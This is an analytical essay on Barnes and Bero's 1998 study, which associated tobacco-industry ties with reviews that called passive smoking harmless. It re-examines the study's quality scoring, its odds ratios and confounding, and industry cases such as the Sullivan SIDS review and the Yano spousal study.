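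This holds as long as the mistakes are unrelated to the conclusions. But suppose the person tracing ties knows which reviews called passive smoking harmless and searches harder for their authors' connections. That person will count sceptics with only trivial links as tied, and will miss industry-funded authors who found harm. Both errors make the gap look wider than it is.

This can happen even with an honest tracer, because scientists who defended tobacco in public attracted journalists and lawyers, which made evidence about them easier to find. The best precaution is to give the tracer a list of names without the articles and require the same searches for each name, although a tracer who knows the field will recognise some of them. Barnes and Bero found ties for two authors or teams whose reviews departed from the industry's position, so they did not search only the industry's defenders.

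How much hidden ties change the numbers depends on how many there were and what the authors who had them concluded. That question belongs with the calculation of the association.

### Why the ties were traceable

A handful of cigarette companies dominated the American market and often acted together through the Tobacco Institute, CIAR and their research council, so anyone looking for ties could search for those names and a few law firms. The companies also had much the same interest in what reviews concluded about passive smoking, so money from any of them could count as the same kind of tie.

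Evidence of the ties existed outside the reviews, partly because lawsuits and leaks made the industry's internal papers public. Few other industries have had to release so many. Tobacco money has since become harder to trace in some respects. BMJ Group's *Tobacco funded research still appearing in top medical journals* reports that tobacco companies have invested billions in medical products, and that publishers and universities struggle to identify who is behind a paper.

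Finally, many scientists at universities, hospitals and health agencies were qualified to review the evidence and had no known ties to the industry. If nearly everyone competent to write a review had worked for a cigarette company, Barnes and Bero could have traced every tie and still had too few authors without ties for a comparison.

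## Grading quality and calculating the association

A careless reviewer can reach the wrong conclusion whoever funds the review. If authors with tobacco ties did worse work, that might explain why they so often called passive smoking harmless. Barnes and Bero had predicted that reviews denying harm would be poor, so they also needed to measure each review's quality.

### How the assessors scored the reviews

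The two trained assessors who classified the conclusions also graded the quality of each review, working independently. They were still blind to the hypotheses and the authors' names. An assessor who knew the hypotheses might have graded reviews that denied harm more harshly, and one who saw the names might have graded the author's reputation instead of the article.

Barnes and Bero adapted their scale from earlier criteria by Andrew Oxman, a specialist in research methods, and his colleagues. In *Guidelines for reading literature reviews*, Oxman and Guyatt (1988) had advised readers to check how a reviewer defined the question, how thoroughly they searched, and how they chose, assessed and combined the studies. A scale turns such checks into items worth points, which add up to a quality score.

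*Systems to Rate the Strength of Scientific Evidence* (West, King and colleagues, 2002) compared 20 systems for judging reviews, including the 1998 scale, for a US government health agency. Bero was one of the report's outside advisers. West and colleagues found that the scale fully covered a review's question, rules for including studies, assessment of their quality, method of combining them, and funding. It partly covered the search, the results and the discussion. It did not cover which health outcomes the reviewer chose or how the reviewer extracted data from the studies.

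West and colleagues put the scale among the five best of the 11 scales and checklists they examined. They also noted that it lacked the instructions most of the others had and that, like most of them, it had not been developed rigorously.

The assessors' scores had a correlation of 0.87, where 1 is perfect. That is high, but scores can be perfectly correlated without agreeing, for example if one assessor always gives a score 0.2 lower than the other. Oxman, Guyatt and colleagues (1991) used a stricter measure, the intraclass correlation, to test a closely related index. This measure exceeded 0.7 in 24 of 40 comparisons between judges and was 0.5 or below in only four.

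Because judges can agree on scores that measure the wrong thing, Oxman and Guyatt (1991), in *Validation of an index of the quality of review articles*, asked people who had written published reviews what they had done. Those who reported more rigorous methods had received higher scores on the matching items. This is good evidence for the index, though its main shortcoming was that judges still had to use their own judgement in applying it. The evidence supports Barnes and Bero's scores only indirectly because they used an adapted scale.

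The assessors could not be blind to the reviews' conclusions because they also had to classify them. An assessor who thought passive smoking was obviously harmful might have given a lower quality grade to a review that denied it. A repeat of the study could solve this by using one pair of assessors to classify the conclusions and another to grade quality from copies with the conclusions removed.

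Scoring the funding item can also reveal a tobacco-industry tie, because the assessor has to read the funding statement, which may name a tobacco company. It would be better to record funding separately from the quality score. Otherwise, the quality score in the regression partly measures the same thing as the ties.

### What a quality score can miss

Assessors who use such a scale can catch a reviewer who never says how he found his studies, or who counts a weak study as heavily as a strong one. They are much less likely to catch one who follows reasonable methods but slants the interpretation of the results.

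A dispute from 1986 shows how that can happen. Peter Lee, the statistician who consulted for the tobacco industry, co-wrote the British study with 47 married lung cancer patients. *Relationship of passive smoking to risk of lung cancer and other smoking-associated diseases* (Lee and colleagues, 1986) was mainly original research, but it also discussed the other evidence, pooling the published studies to get a relative risk of about 1.3. That is well within the 20–50% increase that Peto and Doll thought likely. Yet Lee and his co-authors concluded that any effect on the major smoking diseases "is at most small, and may not exist at all". In a letter answering Peto and Doll, Lee insisted that this conclusion came from all the available evidence and not just from their own small study.

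The two sides had almost the same number but disagreed about how to interpret it. Peto and Doll (1986), in *Prof. Peto and Sir Richard Doll reply*, pointed out that they had described biases in both directions, while Lee's paper mentioned only biases that would make passive smoking look more dangerous than it is. An assessor who checked whether each side had discussed bias could give both credit. To notice the slant, the assessor would need to know which biases were missing, and few assessors know a field that well.

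Reviewers can also slant a review by choosing which outcomes to cover, and the 1998 scale did not grade that choice. Law complained that Lee's 1992 book on passive smoking did not examine respiratory disease in children, one of the two areas where Law considered the evidence conclusive. A book limited to adults can still earn full marks for a clear question and consistent rules for including studies.

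Some rating systems do cover interpretation. *Missing and accounted for*, a 2011 survey of public health reviews, used ten criteria, one of which was whether the data supported the author's interpretation. Among the reviews that met four criteria or fewer, 82% failed that one. An item like this would have been useful in 1998, but it requires assessors to judge the evidence themselves, and on a subject as disputed as passive smoking, their own opinions would affect the scores.

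The choice of scale can also matter. West and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers applied 25 quality scales to the same 17 trials of the blood thinner heparin. The same trial could rate as high quality on one scale and low quality on another. A finding that quality had no clear link with the reviews' conclusions therefore applies only to the scale used to measure it.

### Poor methods were common everywhere

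Barnes and Bero had already graded original research in a similar way. In their 1997 comparison of symposium and journal articles, two assessors, again blinded, scored each article from 0 to 1. The journal articles scored higher. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 27 times in 1,000. According to Bero, the journal articles also did better on most of the individual criteria.

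Barnes and Bero found that the scores differed by place of publication but had no clear association with either the funding that authors acknowledged or the conclusions they reached. The finding on funding is weaker than it looks, because only 22% of symposium articles disclosed any. Tobacco money may well have supported some of the articles that named no sponsor.

Reviews of epidemiology were often careless even when no tobacco company was involved. For *Quality of reviews in epidemiology* (1998), Breslow, Ross and Weed searched every 1995 issue of seven widely read epidemiology journals and found 29 reviews. More than 60% were not systematic. The search methods were missing or incomplete in 79%, and the rules for including studies in 83%. Some reviewers may have searched carefully without describing it, but readers could not tell.

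Systematic reviews were not reliably better. *Quality of Systematic Reviews of Observational Nontherapeutic Studies* (Shamliyan, Kane and Jansen, 2010) examined 145 such reviews published up to 2008. Fewer than half met any given quality criterion, and only 2% recorded who had sponsored the individual studies.

Very few of the 106 reviews in the 1998 study were systematic. If nearly all of them were mediocre, their quality scores would have been close together, making any effect of quality hard to detect.

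### The four numbers behind the association

The association between ties and conclusions comes down to a table with four numbers.

| | "Not harmful" | Other conclusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors with known tobacco ties | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Authors without known ties | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| Total | 39 | 67 | 106 |

Of the reviews, 37% called passive smoking harmless. If ties had made no difference, about 11 of the 31 reviews by authors with tobacco-industry ties would have done so, but 29 did.

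The odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were 29 to 2, or 14.5, for reviews by tied authors and 10 to 65, or about 0.15, for reviews by other authors. Dividing the first by the second gives a crude odds ratio of 94, which is not yet adjusted for quality or any other factor.

To see how uncertain the 94 is, take its natural logarithm, which is 4.55. The standard error of that logarithm depends on the four counts:

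√(1/29 + 1/2 + 1/10 + 1/65) = 0.81

The 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of 4.55, from 2.97 to 6.13. Converting back from logarithms gives an odds ratio between about 19 and 458.

The interval is wide mostly because only two reviews by tied authors departed from the industry's position. Those two reviews contribute the term 1/2, which makes up more than three quarters of the sum under the square root. The interval would be almost as wide in a study with thousands of reviews by authors without ties if it still had only two such exceptions.

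The ratio of probabilities is easier to understand. Dividing 29/31 by 10/75 gives 7.0, with a 95% interval of 3.9 to 12.6.

### Why "88 times more likely" is wrong

The BMJ news item's figure of 88 cannot be a ratio of likelihoods. Reviews by authors without industry ties called passive smoking harmless 13% of the time, and 88 times 13% is more than 1,100%. Even if every review by tied authors had denied the harm, those reviews would have been only 7.5 times as likely to do so as reviews by authors without ties.

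The 88 is an odds ratio, which has no such ceiling. As the share of tied authors who deny harm approaches 100%, the odds of denial rise without limit. An increase in that share from 94% to 99% raises the odds from about 15 to 99.

Bero makes a similar mistake. She later wrote that reviews calling passive smoking harmless were "about 90 times more likely" to have tobacco industry funding than those calling it harmful. This reverses the comparison by grouping reviews by conclusion and comparing how often their authors had ties. Of the 39 "not harmful" reviews, 29 (74%) had authors with ties, compared with two of the other 67 (3%), a ratio of about 25. "Funding" is also too strong, because Barnes and Bero counted any tie between an author and the industry.

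The odds ratio is 94 whether we compare how often reviews with and without industry ties found passive smoking not harmful, or how often reviews with each conclusion had industry ties. The ratio of probabilities is 7 for the first comparison and 25 for the second. The odds ratio's symmetry is convenient for statisticians, and logistic regression produces odds ratios anyway, so there was nothing wrong with calculating one.

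The BMJ item has a second error: it reported that 31 of the 39 "not harmful" reviews had authors with industry ties. The study's abstract gives 29, and so does the next sentence of the BMJ item. The figure of 31 also can't be right because the ten reviews by other authors would bring the total to 41.

### The adjusted results

Barnes and Bero then used logistic regression to see whether other features of the reviews could account for the association. Their equation had six terms:

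log(odds of "not harmful") = a + b₁ × tie + b₂ × quality + b₃ × not peer reviewed + b₄ × lung cancer + b₅ × heart disease + b₆ × year

As with the restaurant critics, each *b* converts to an odds ratio. Bero's chapter has the full results.

| Factor | Odds ratio | 95% interval | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco industry tie | 88.4 | 16.4 to 476.5 | under 0.001 |
| Quality score | 1.5 | under 0.1 to 67.5 | 0.83 |
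| Not peer reviewed, compared with peer reviewed | 1.3 | 0.3 to 5.4 | 0.70 |
| Topic was lung cancer, compared with other outcomes | 1.6 | 0.2 to 10.3 | 0.63 |
| Topic was heart disease, compared with other outcomes | 1.6 | 0.2 to 14.7 | 0.67 |
| Year of publication | 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.3 | 0.45 |

Adjusting for measured quality, peer review, topic and date lowered the odds ratio for ties only from 94 to 88, so differences in these factors do not explain why tied authors reached the conclusion they did. Barnes and Bero added that ties were the only factor associated with the conclusion "no matter how we analysed the data", so they evidently ran more than one analysis.

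The odds ratio of 88.4 looks less alarming when converted to a probability. If a review has a 13% chance of concluding that passive smoking is not harmful when its author has no industry ties, multiplying the odds by 88.4 raises that chance to 93%. The ends of the interval, 16.4 and 476.5, correspond to 72% and 99%. The estimate is informative despite the wide interval, because at every value in it a large majority of reviews by authors with industry ties deny the harm.

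The results for the other factors are much less informative. Bero concludes that quality was not associated with the reviews' conclusions, but the data don't establish this. The odds ratio for quality is 1.5, and the interval runs from about 0.03 to 67.5, so better reviews might have been far more likely to deny harm or far less likely. Bero also concludes that sponsorship seems to influence the conclusions "independent of methodological quality". That is reasonable as far as the quality score goes, because the association with ties remained after adjusting for it.

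The interval is wide partly because of the units. If the score ran from 0 to 1, as it did in 1997, the odds ratio compares the worst possible review with the best possible one, and few pairs of real reviews differ that much. For two reviews 0.3 apart, the interval shrinks to between about 0.4 and 3.5, which is still too wide to show that quality made no difference. Concluding that it made none would be the same kind of mistake as taking the nonsignificant British study as evidence that passive smoking was safe.

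The results also don't rule out an effect of peer review or topic. The narrow interval for year is misleading because it seems to describe a difference of one year. Over the 15 years from 1980 to 1995, an annual odds ratio of 0.9 compounds to 0.2, and one of 1.3 compounds to about 51. The reviews could have become either much less or much more likely to deny harm as the evidence accumulated.

Symposium articles tended to be of lower quality and more often had authors with industry ties, so the regression had few reviews with which to separate the effects of quality, symposium publication and ties. A study designed to measure the effect of quality would need many good reviews by authors with ties and many bad ones by authors without them.

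### How much depends on a few reviews

A common rule of thumb for logistic regression is to have at least ten cases of the rarer outcome for each term in the equation. Barnes and Bero had 39 "not harmful" reviews and six terms, or 6.5 per term. With so few cases, logistic regression tends to exaggerate odds ratios, and its confidence intervals are less reliable. One simple correction is to add half a review to each of the four cells in the table, which reduces the crude odds ratio from 94 to 74.

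A bigger weakness is that the crude odds ratio depends heavily on only two exceptions. If the classifiers had put one of those two reviews in the "not harmful" column, the ratio would have been 195, and if they had put both there, it would have been infinite. Small changes elsewhere in the table also have large effects.

| What if… | Tied authors: "not harmful" | Others: "not harmful" | Odds ratio | Ratio of probabilities |
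|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 29 of 31 | 10 of 75 | 94 | 7.0 |
| Two tied authors' reviews were really undecided | 27 of 31 | 10 of 75 | 44 | 6.5 |
| Ten of them were really undecided | 19 of 31 | 10 of 75 | 10 | 4.6 |
| Five tied authors who denied harm had ties too trivial to count | 24 of 26 | 15 of 80 | 52 | 4.9 |
| Five of the ten other authors who denied harm had hidden ties | 34 of 36 | 5 of 70 | 221 | 13.2 |
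| Six of the 65 other authors who did not deny harm had hidden ties | 29 of 37 | 10 of 69 | 21 | 5.4 |

For simplicity, the table assumes each review has one author and puts "undecided" reviews in the other column. Its odds ratios range from 10 to 221, so the exact figure of 88 is not very meaningful. The ratio of probabilities is much steadier. Reclassifying two reviews cuts the odds ratio by more than half but lowers the ratio of probabilities only from 7.0 to 6.5.

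The last two rows show how hidden ties would change the association. The published figures understate it if the authors who concealed ties agreed with the industry, and overstate it if most of them didn't. If six of the 75 reviews by authors without known ties had hidden ties, that would be 8%, the same as the rate of undeclared conflicts in the check of 163 journal articles. Even if all six were among the 65 reviews that did not deny harm, tied authors would still have been over five times as likely to deny it. About 48 of those 65 would need to have had hidden ties to remove the association entirely. It is hard to believe that the industry secretly had ties to that many reviewers who didn't support it.

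The calculations also treat the 106 reviews as independent, although some authors probably wrote several. If the overlap meant that the reviews contained only as much information as 53 independent ones, the interval for the crude odds ratio would widen to between about 10 and 880, and its lower end would still be far above 1.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Recounting the reviews cannot correct for a confounder that Barnes and Bero never measured. The obvious candidate is the author's earlier opinion. Perhaps some scientists already doubted that passive smoking was harmful, and this doubt both attracted tobacco money and determined what they wrote.

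Epidemiologists have a way of calculating how strong such a factor would need to be, called the E-value. Suppose the hidden factor is *r* times as common among authors with ties as among the others, and makes a "not harmful" conclusion *s* times as likely. If ties themselves have no effect, the largest ratio of probabilities that the factor can produce is:

r × s / (r + s − 1)

The E-value is the shared value of *r* and *s* at which the factor would account for the whole association. For a ratio of 7.0, it is 7.0 + √(7.0 × 6.0), or about 13.5. A hidden confounder would have to be about 13.5 times as common among authors with industry ties and also make the conclusion about 13.5 times as likely. One of the two links could be weaker if the other were stronger. To move the lower end of the ratio's interval from 3.9 to 1, both links would need to be about 7.3.

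This calculation uses the crude ratio of probabilities, which should be close enough because adjustment barely changed the odds ratio. Treating the odds ratio of 88 as a ratio of probabilities would give an E-value of 176 and make the finding look far more robust than it is.

A confounder linked by a factor of 13.5 to both the exposure and the outcome would be extraordinary in most of epidemiology, where diet or income rarely has effects that large. It is more plausible here, because an author's earlier opinion of passive smoking is very nearly the same thing as the review's conclusion.

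Suppose 96% of the tied authors were already sceptics, compared with 9% of the others, and 97% of sceptics and 5% of non-sceptics wrote "not harmful" reviews, whether or not they had ties. Then 93% of the tied authors' reviews and 13% of the others' would deny the harm, almost exactly as in the real study. The companies could have produced this result by choosing almost only authors who already agreed with them, without their money changing anyone's mind.

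## Whether tobacco money changed conclusions or chose authors who already held them

Barnes and Bero's table has one conclusion for each review, so it cannot show what the same author would have written without a tobacco tie. Tobacco companies could have changed what authors wrote by paying them, or they could have chosen authors who already agreed with them. They could also have increased the number of reviews by commissioning articles that nobody would otherwise have written, which is what Barnes and Bero meant by "flooding" the literature.

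### What each explanation predicts

Suppose the tobacco companies had never paid a scientist. If the gap arose because money changed conclusions, authors with industry ties would have written much like everyone else, and about four of their 31 reviews would have called passive smoking harmless instead of 29. If it arose because the companies chose authors who were already sceptical, those authors would have written the same 29 reviews anyway. If the companies commissioned the reviews, most of the 31 would not have been written.

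The number of commissioned reviews cannot explain the gap by itself. If 31 reviews had been commissioned from randomly chosen scientists who were then left alone, about four would have called passive smoking harmless. But commissioning changes how divided the field looks. Of all the reviews, 37% called passive smoking harmless, compared with 13% when the tied authors' reviews are excluded.

The explanations should also leave different evidence. If the sponsor influenced an author, the author's text should move towards the sponsor's position after the money or the sponsor's comments arrive. If the sponsor chose an author who already agreed, that author should have been publishing doubts about the harms of passive smoking before the funding and should continue afterwards. If the company commissioned the review, the idea should have come from the company, and the review should have a budget.

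Another clue is that only two of the tied authors' 31 reviews went against the industry. If 15 of the 31 came from people with no settled opinion, at least 13 of those 15 must have sided with the industry, whereas we would expect two if they had reached that conclusion as often as the other authors did. The companies must have chosen almost only sceptics, put very effective pressure on the rest, or dropped people who disagreed.

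### The review of sudden infant death

Sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) is the unexplained death of an apparently healthy baby, usually during sleep. In 1997 California's Environmental Protection Agency listed the mother's smoking in pregnancy and the baby's exposure to smoke after birth as independent risk factors: each raises the risk even after allowing for the other. Women who smoke while pregnant often still smoke after the birth, so the two effects are hard to separate, and a reviewer could reasonably have been less sure than the agency about exposure after birth.

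In *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review*, Tong, England and Glantz (2005) reconstructed how Philip Morris came to pay for the review. They searched an archive of 40 million pages of industry papers and found 30 relevant documents, including two drafts of the review and the company's formal comments on the first draft.

Philip Morris executives feared that concern for babies would give people a powerful emotional reason to demand smoke-free homes, workplaces and public areas. After the EPA's 1992 report, the company's Swiss subsidiary looked for "independent" consultants to publish on secondhand smoke. The statistician Peter Lee and Allison Thornton wrote the first review. They suggested that incomplete control for confounders could explain the link between parents' smoking and SIDS. By 2004 only one article had cited their review.

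In 1997 Philip Morris commissioned another consultant, Frank Sullivan, to review all the possible risk factors for SIDS, with Susan Barlow as co-author. *Tobacco industry pays scientists to challenge secondhand smoke's link to infant death* (2005), a press statement from Glantz's university, UCSF, reports that Philip Morris would supply the literature review, Sullivan would write the paper, and the budget was $50,000 to $100,000. According to an internal assessment, the project was expected to provide the scientific background for "a policy on the acceptability of smoking around children".

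In his first draft, Sullivan concluded that exposure to smoke before birth and exposure after birth were independent risk factors for sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS). A Philip Morris executive questioned this, the company sent its comments, and Sullivan met its scientific executives. In his final draft, he attributed most of the effect to smoking in pregnancy and called the effects of exposure after birth "less well established". To support the new conclusion, he added Lee and Thornton's review, criticism of a National Cancer Institute report that called secondhand smoke a cause of SIDS, and a 1999 study that found no link but was too small to rule one out.

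The British journal *Paediatric and Perinatal Epidemiology* published the review in April 2001. Sullivan and Barlow acknowledged Philip Morris's funding but not the company's part in preparing the text. By July 2004, at least 19 other papers had cited the review.

Philip Morris replied that Sullivan had been free to publish what he wanted, according to HealthDay's *Tobacco Giant Downplayed Smoking Link to SIDS* (2005). The company also denied breaking its 1998 settlement with 46 American states, in which tobacco companies agreed to stop creating controversy about the evidence on smoking and disease. Sullivan may well have been free, and he still wrote that smoking in pregnancy can endanger the fetus. But an author can be free to refuse a change and still make it because a client asked.

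Sullivan's drafts are better evidence of influence than any comparison between authors, because authors with and without tobacco ties also differ in their training, in the diseases they cover and, above all, in what they already believe. The drafts have the same author, the same subject and nearly the same evidence. Sullivan's earlier opinion cannot explain the change between them, because the first draft shows what he concluded before Philip Morris commented. The company had already hired him by then, so the commission alone had not produced the conclusion it wanted, and it had not picked someone who already agreed with it.

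The company's comments are the most likely explanation for his change of mind, because an inconclusive study and a review that the industry had paid for were poor grounds for backing away from his earlier conclusion. Still, the 1999 study may have been new to him, and a sponsor's criticism can be correct.

One case is weak evidence of how often this happened, especially since Tong and colleagues went looking for the company's influence on this particular review. Estimating the frequency would require drafts of many industry-funded reviews, chosen without knowing how the reviews had turned out. A yes-or-no classification might also have missed the change. Sullivan and Barlow called the effects of exposure after birth "less well established", not absent, so someone checking only for a conclusion of "not harmful" could have recorded the same answer for both drafts.

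### Recruiting consultants

The industry's plans for its consultants are better evidence that it selected authors and increased the number of reviews. In the 1988 proposal, the planners settled the purpose of the reviews, "to keep the controversy alive", before anyone wrote them. They proposed teams in key countries across Europe, the Americas, Australia and the Far East. In each country, one coordinating scientist and American lawyers would organise scientists to review the literature or do research.

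The industry did build such teams. Bero describes consultants the industry paid to criticise independent research at conferences, in articles and books, in the media and at trials. They also set up a scientific society on indoor air. Ragnar Rylander, a Swedish professor, had long-standing secret links to Philip Morris while he organised scientific congresses and coordinated research at the company's German laboratory. A University of Geneva commission concluded that he had acted as a sponsored agent of the industry rather than as an independent researcher.

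Tobacco-industry lawyers looked for scientists who would be useful to the industry. In 1978 Ernest Pepples, Brown and Williamson's general counsel, wrote that the industry had designed some special projects to find scientists and doctors who might serve as its witnesses. The industry's research council awarded at least $14.6 million for special projects between 1972 and 1991. According to *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program*, scientific merit played little role in the choice of outside projects.

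Selecting scientists for their opinions is harder if they must also look independent. Chapman (2005), in *Research from tobacco industry affiliated authors*, quotes a plan to recruit consultants with no earlier connection to tobacco companies and "no previous record on the primary issue" (secondhand smoke). These scientists may still have had opinions, and recruiters could have asked about them privately. But if many of the authors with industry ties were recruited this way, it is less likely that nearly all of them were already committed sceptics.

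Some authors held the view before the industry funded their studies, at least by their own account. In *Japanese spousal study*, a 2005 letter, Lee wrote that after Hirayama's paper he showed how counting some smokers as non-smokers could create a false appearance of risk. The industry "then agreed to support" a study of the problem in England. Lee does not say whether he was already an industry consultant.

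In Quillette's *Dogmatism, Data, and Public Health* (2023), Geoffrey Kabat gives a similar account of James Enstrom, his co-author on the 2003 Californian paper. The American Cancer Society had supported Enstrom's research for years. Kabat says that its new head of epidemiology, Michael Thun, withdrew support for the passive smoking analysis once Enstrom's scepticism was clear, which left tobacco money as the only option. If so, Enstrom's opinion led to his industry tie, and the society helped determine who took tobacco money by turning him away.

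Enstrom's 1979 review pointed towards harm. Industry funding could have changed his view by 2003, but so could 24 years of research. Sullivan's drafts are easier to interpret because little else happened between them.

### The Japanese spousal study

The study that tobacco companies commissioned to rebut Hirayama was original research rather than a review, but its records show what the companies did when a scientist they had hired disagreed with them. The companies reasonably asked how many of the wives Hirayama counted as non-smokers secretly smoked.

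In April 1991 Robert Pages of Philip Morris wrote that there was "a very good chance" the study would contradict what he called the apologists for Hirayama. Hong and Bero found memos in which executives discussed using CIAR, the industry's research centre, as a cover, but Philip Morris and five other companies ended up paying directly. The law firm Covington and Burling received $30,000 for managing the project, and Lee received $5,000 as a consultant. Christopher Proctor, a scientist then at the law firm and later at British American Tobacco, supervised the work. Two Japanese professors, Eiji Yano and Jun Kagawa, were to be the principal investigators.

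Interviewers questioned 400 wives in Osaka and Shizuoka, and a Reynolds laboratory tested their urine for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. Of the 318 women who said they did not smoke, 28 had levels typical of smokers. Proctor's drafts presented this as a high rate of concealed smoking.

Yano disagreed in *Japanese spousal smoking study revisited* (2005). Eight of the 78 women who said they smoked had tested as non-smokers, and he argued that if smoking was shameful for a Japanese woman, nobody would claim it falsely. He concluded that the urine test was unreliable. A hundred non-smoking wives also wore nicotine monitors for a week, and the readings matched what the women had said about their exposure but did not match the urine test.

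Yano first saw a draft in October 1992 and objected. Proctor sent back a version with the conclusions "somewhat watered down", but they still could not agree. On 7 July 1993 Yano wrote that there were fundamental issues to settle. Nineteen days later Proctor recommended to the companies that Lee submit the paper instead. Lee published it as sole author in 1995. Yano says he did not consent and learned of the publication seven years later from Hong and Bero's article. Hong and Bero had also found earlier drafts with Yano's name on them, but he says he neither wrote nor saw those drafts.

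Lee is right about part of the statistical argument. Cotinine was above the threshold in 90% of the women who said they smoked and 9% of those who said they did not, so the test evidently could identify active smokers, even if it was poor at measuring passive smoking. Lee is also right that counting smokers as non-smokers makes a husband's smoking look more dangerous to his wife than it is. Yano had argued that random errors of this kind would make the risk look smaller.

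But Lee's paper left out the monitor readings, which he says he never saw. It also gave little space to a result that weakened another industry argument, that less healthy diets and habits in smokers' households might explain Hirayama's finding. Answers to only three of 54 questions about diet and lifestyle differed significantly between wives exposed to smoke and wives who were not, about as many as chance would produce. Lee replies that the sample was probably too small and that he simplified the paper after a journal rejected it.

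The companies replaced Yano after he disagreed, which fits neither influence nor ordinary selection well. Nobody changed his mind, and Proctor had not recruited a known ally. Anyone counting articles in 1995 would have found one, by a tied author who agreed with the industry. Yano's version did not appear for another ten years, partly because he had decided not to pursue publication. CIAR refused to keep funding Arthur Penn after he found harm in chickens, which could also have reduced the number of dissenting articles. If the same thing happened with reviews, the two exceptions among the 31 understate how many paid authors disagreed.

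### A tie does not make a conclusion false

Whether Lee's argument about concealed smoking is correct does not depend on who pays him. Kabat makes the same point about his own case, and complains that few of the more than 180 online responses the *BMJ* received to the Californian paper dealt with its ten tables of data. He is right that naming a funder does not refute a result, and the 1998 association cannot show that any particular review was wrong.

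A tie is still a reason to check a study, and checking sometimes uncovers a problem. Bero describes a CIAR-funded study which concluded that good ventilation could keep the air clean with moderate amounts of smoking. Witnesses used it to argue that smoking restrictions were unnecessary. A Congressional subcommittee later found that the study's data had been altered and fabricated. Most readers of a review cannot investigate like that, so they can reasonably be more cautious about authors with a stake in the answer.

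*Tobacco Control*, a specialist journal, decided in 2005 to keep accepting industry papers. Chapman wrote in an editorial that a ban would lose "the occasional honest paper" and allow industry lawyers to call the journal biased. The journal would instead require authors to state how long their industry ties had lasted, how much money was involved, and whether anyone else could delay or vet publication. They would also have to name everyone who had contributed intellectually. Under that rule, Sullivan and Barlow would have had to mention the Philip Morris executives.

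### Money and zeal on the other side

Bero acknowledges grants from the American Cancer Society and a Californian research programme on tobacco-related disease. The American Cancer Society is a prominent opponent of smoking and attacked Enstrom and Kabat's paper before publication. If funding from an interested party is grounds for suspicion, so are Bero's grants.

Barnes and Bero partly guarded against bias by blinding their assessors, but blinding did not cover the choice of question or the decision about what counted as a tie. It also could not protect later work, such as Hong and Bero's document searches. Bero's later claims sometimes go further than her data, as when she called the industry's argument about publication bias "invalid", and they tend to err in favour of her position. None of this changes the four numbers in the table. The best test would be for a team that included sceptics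 to classify the 106 reviews again.

People can also distort evidence without being paid, if they believe the cause is good. Mark Cope and David Allison named this "white hat bias" in 2010. They found that most citations of two papers reporting no effect of sugary drinks on obesity misrepresented the results. Allison took money from the food and drink industry. *The impact of investigator bias in nutrition research* complains that critics of industry bias ignore similar bias where no industry is involved.

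There was zeal in the tobacco dispute as well. Yano reports that Japanese anti-smoking campaigners treated Hirayama's study as sacrosanct and demanded that Yano's medical school censor him, although he was defending Hirayama's result. Kabat, who sat on the EPA's panel in the early 1990s, says he was the only one of its 15 members to stress the weaknesses of the studies. He calls the panel's verdict "predetermined". Bero accepts that public health groups tend to emphasise harm when they present risks, but adds that they have less money and rarely act together.

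White hat bias could have pushed some of the 75 reviews by authors without tobacco ties towards finding harm. It would then account for part of the gap, but the table can't show whether it did. The bias would have misled those authors only if passive smoking is not harmful.

### Kabat's case that the evidence was overstated

Kabat's doubts go back to 1985, when he and his colleagues saw no clear association between passive smoking and lung cancer in their own data, though they thought they had too few cases to draw a conclusion. He argues that most researchers measured exposure crudely, that some of the largest studies found no clear association, and that advocates chose the results that suited them.

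Kabat's main evidence is the Californian study of over 100,000 people. He and Enstrom found no significant link with passive smoking, but in the same data even people who smoked only one to nine cigarettes a day had raised death rates from lung cancer, heart disease and chronic lung disease, and these rates rose with the amount smoked. Kabat thinks readers should judge the absence of any trend among passive smokers in light of these results.

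The difference in dose weakens the comparison. Peto and Doll estimated from nicotine that a smoker's spouse takes in the equivalent of about a tenth of a cigarette a day. By that estimate, the lightest smokers in the Californian study took in roughly 10 to 90 times as much. A study can easily detect the effect of the larger dose and still miss a 10% or 20% increase in risk from the smaller one.

Thun objected that in the decades before 1960 everyone breathed other people's smoke, so there was no unexposed group. Kabat replied that roughly half of people lived in homes without a smoker and that most women did not work outside the home. This rebuts the claim that everyone was exposed, but smoke in other places would still have narrowed the difference between the exposed and unexposed groups.

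Kabat says that his results are well within the range of other American studies. This is plausible, because Givens and colleagues reduced the American estimate to 1.10 after allowing for missing studies. But a relative risk of 1.10 is still an increase. Kabat has a reasonable case that the risk is smaller and less certain than campaigners implied. If he is right, some of the other authors exaggerated, but that would not make the 29 "not harmful" reviews correct.

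### Why "bias" needs a reference answer

The four numbers in the table are enough to calculate an association. Bias is a systematic departure from the right answer, so detecting it requires establishing that answer independently of the reviews. If passive smoking is harmful, 94% of the tied authors' reviews were wrong, compared with 13% of the others. If it is harmless, only 6% of the tied authors' reviews were wrong, compared with up to 87% of the others, and the bias would be on the public health side.

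Current evidence supports the conclusion that passive smoking is harmful. Researchers gathered much of it after the last of the 106 reviews came out, so that part is independent of the reviews. But an author whose conclusion now looks wrong may not have been biased when writing it.

It would be fairer to compare each review with what a careful reader would have concluded from the studies available when it appeared. The official reports of 1986 and 1992 approximate that conclusion. Barnes and Bero adjusted for the year of publication, which is not the same as judging each review against the evidence of its year. Someone repeating their study could count how often authors with and without industry ties called passive smoking harmless after 1986. It would also be worth comparing the reviews with a pooled estimate calculated by a rule fixed beforehand, since Kabat thinks the EPA's panel had made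 up its mind in advance.

Researchers can use a reference answer to identify which group went wrong, but they still need evidence like Sullivan's drafts or the letters about Yano to learn why.

### The ten dissenting reviews without known ties

Ten of the 39 "not harmful" reviews, or 26%, were by authors without known industry ties. Judging by known ties, anyone who inferred a tie from a "not harmful" conclusion would have been wrong about those ten. Some of the ten may have had authors with hidden ties, and some may have appeared early or covered a disease with no proven link to passive smoking. But unless all ten had authors with hidden ties, scientists could reach the industry's conclusion without its money.

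The ten also help to estimate how many sceptical reviewers the companies could have recruited. If influence explains the whole gap, about 13% of reviewers would have denied the harm without the industry's influence. If selection explains it, the figure is 37%, and the industry had ties to about three quarters of the sceptics' reviews. In Bero's earlier comparison, 20% of ordinary journal articles on passive smoking agreed with the industry. That suggests there were too few sceptics for selection alone to explain the gap, unless they also wrote more than their share of reviews.

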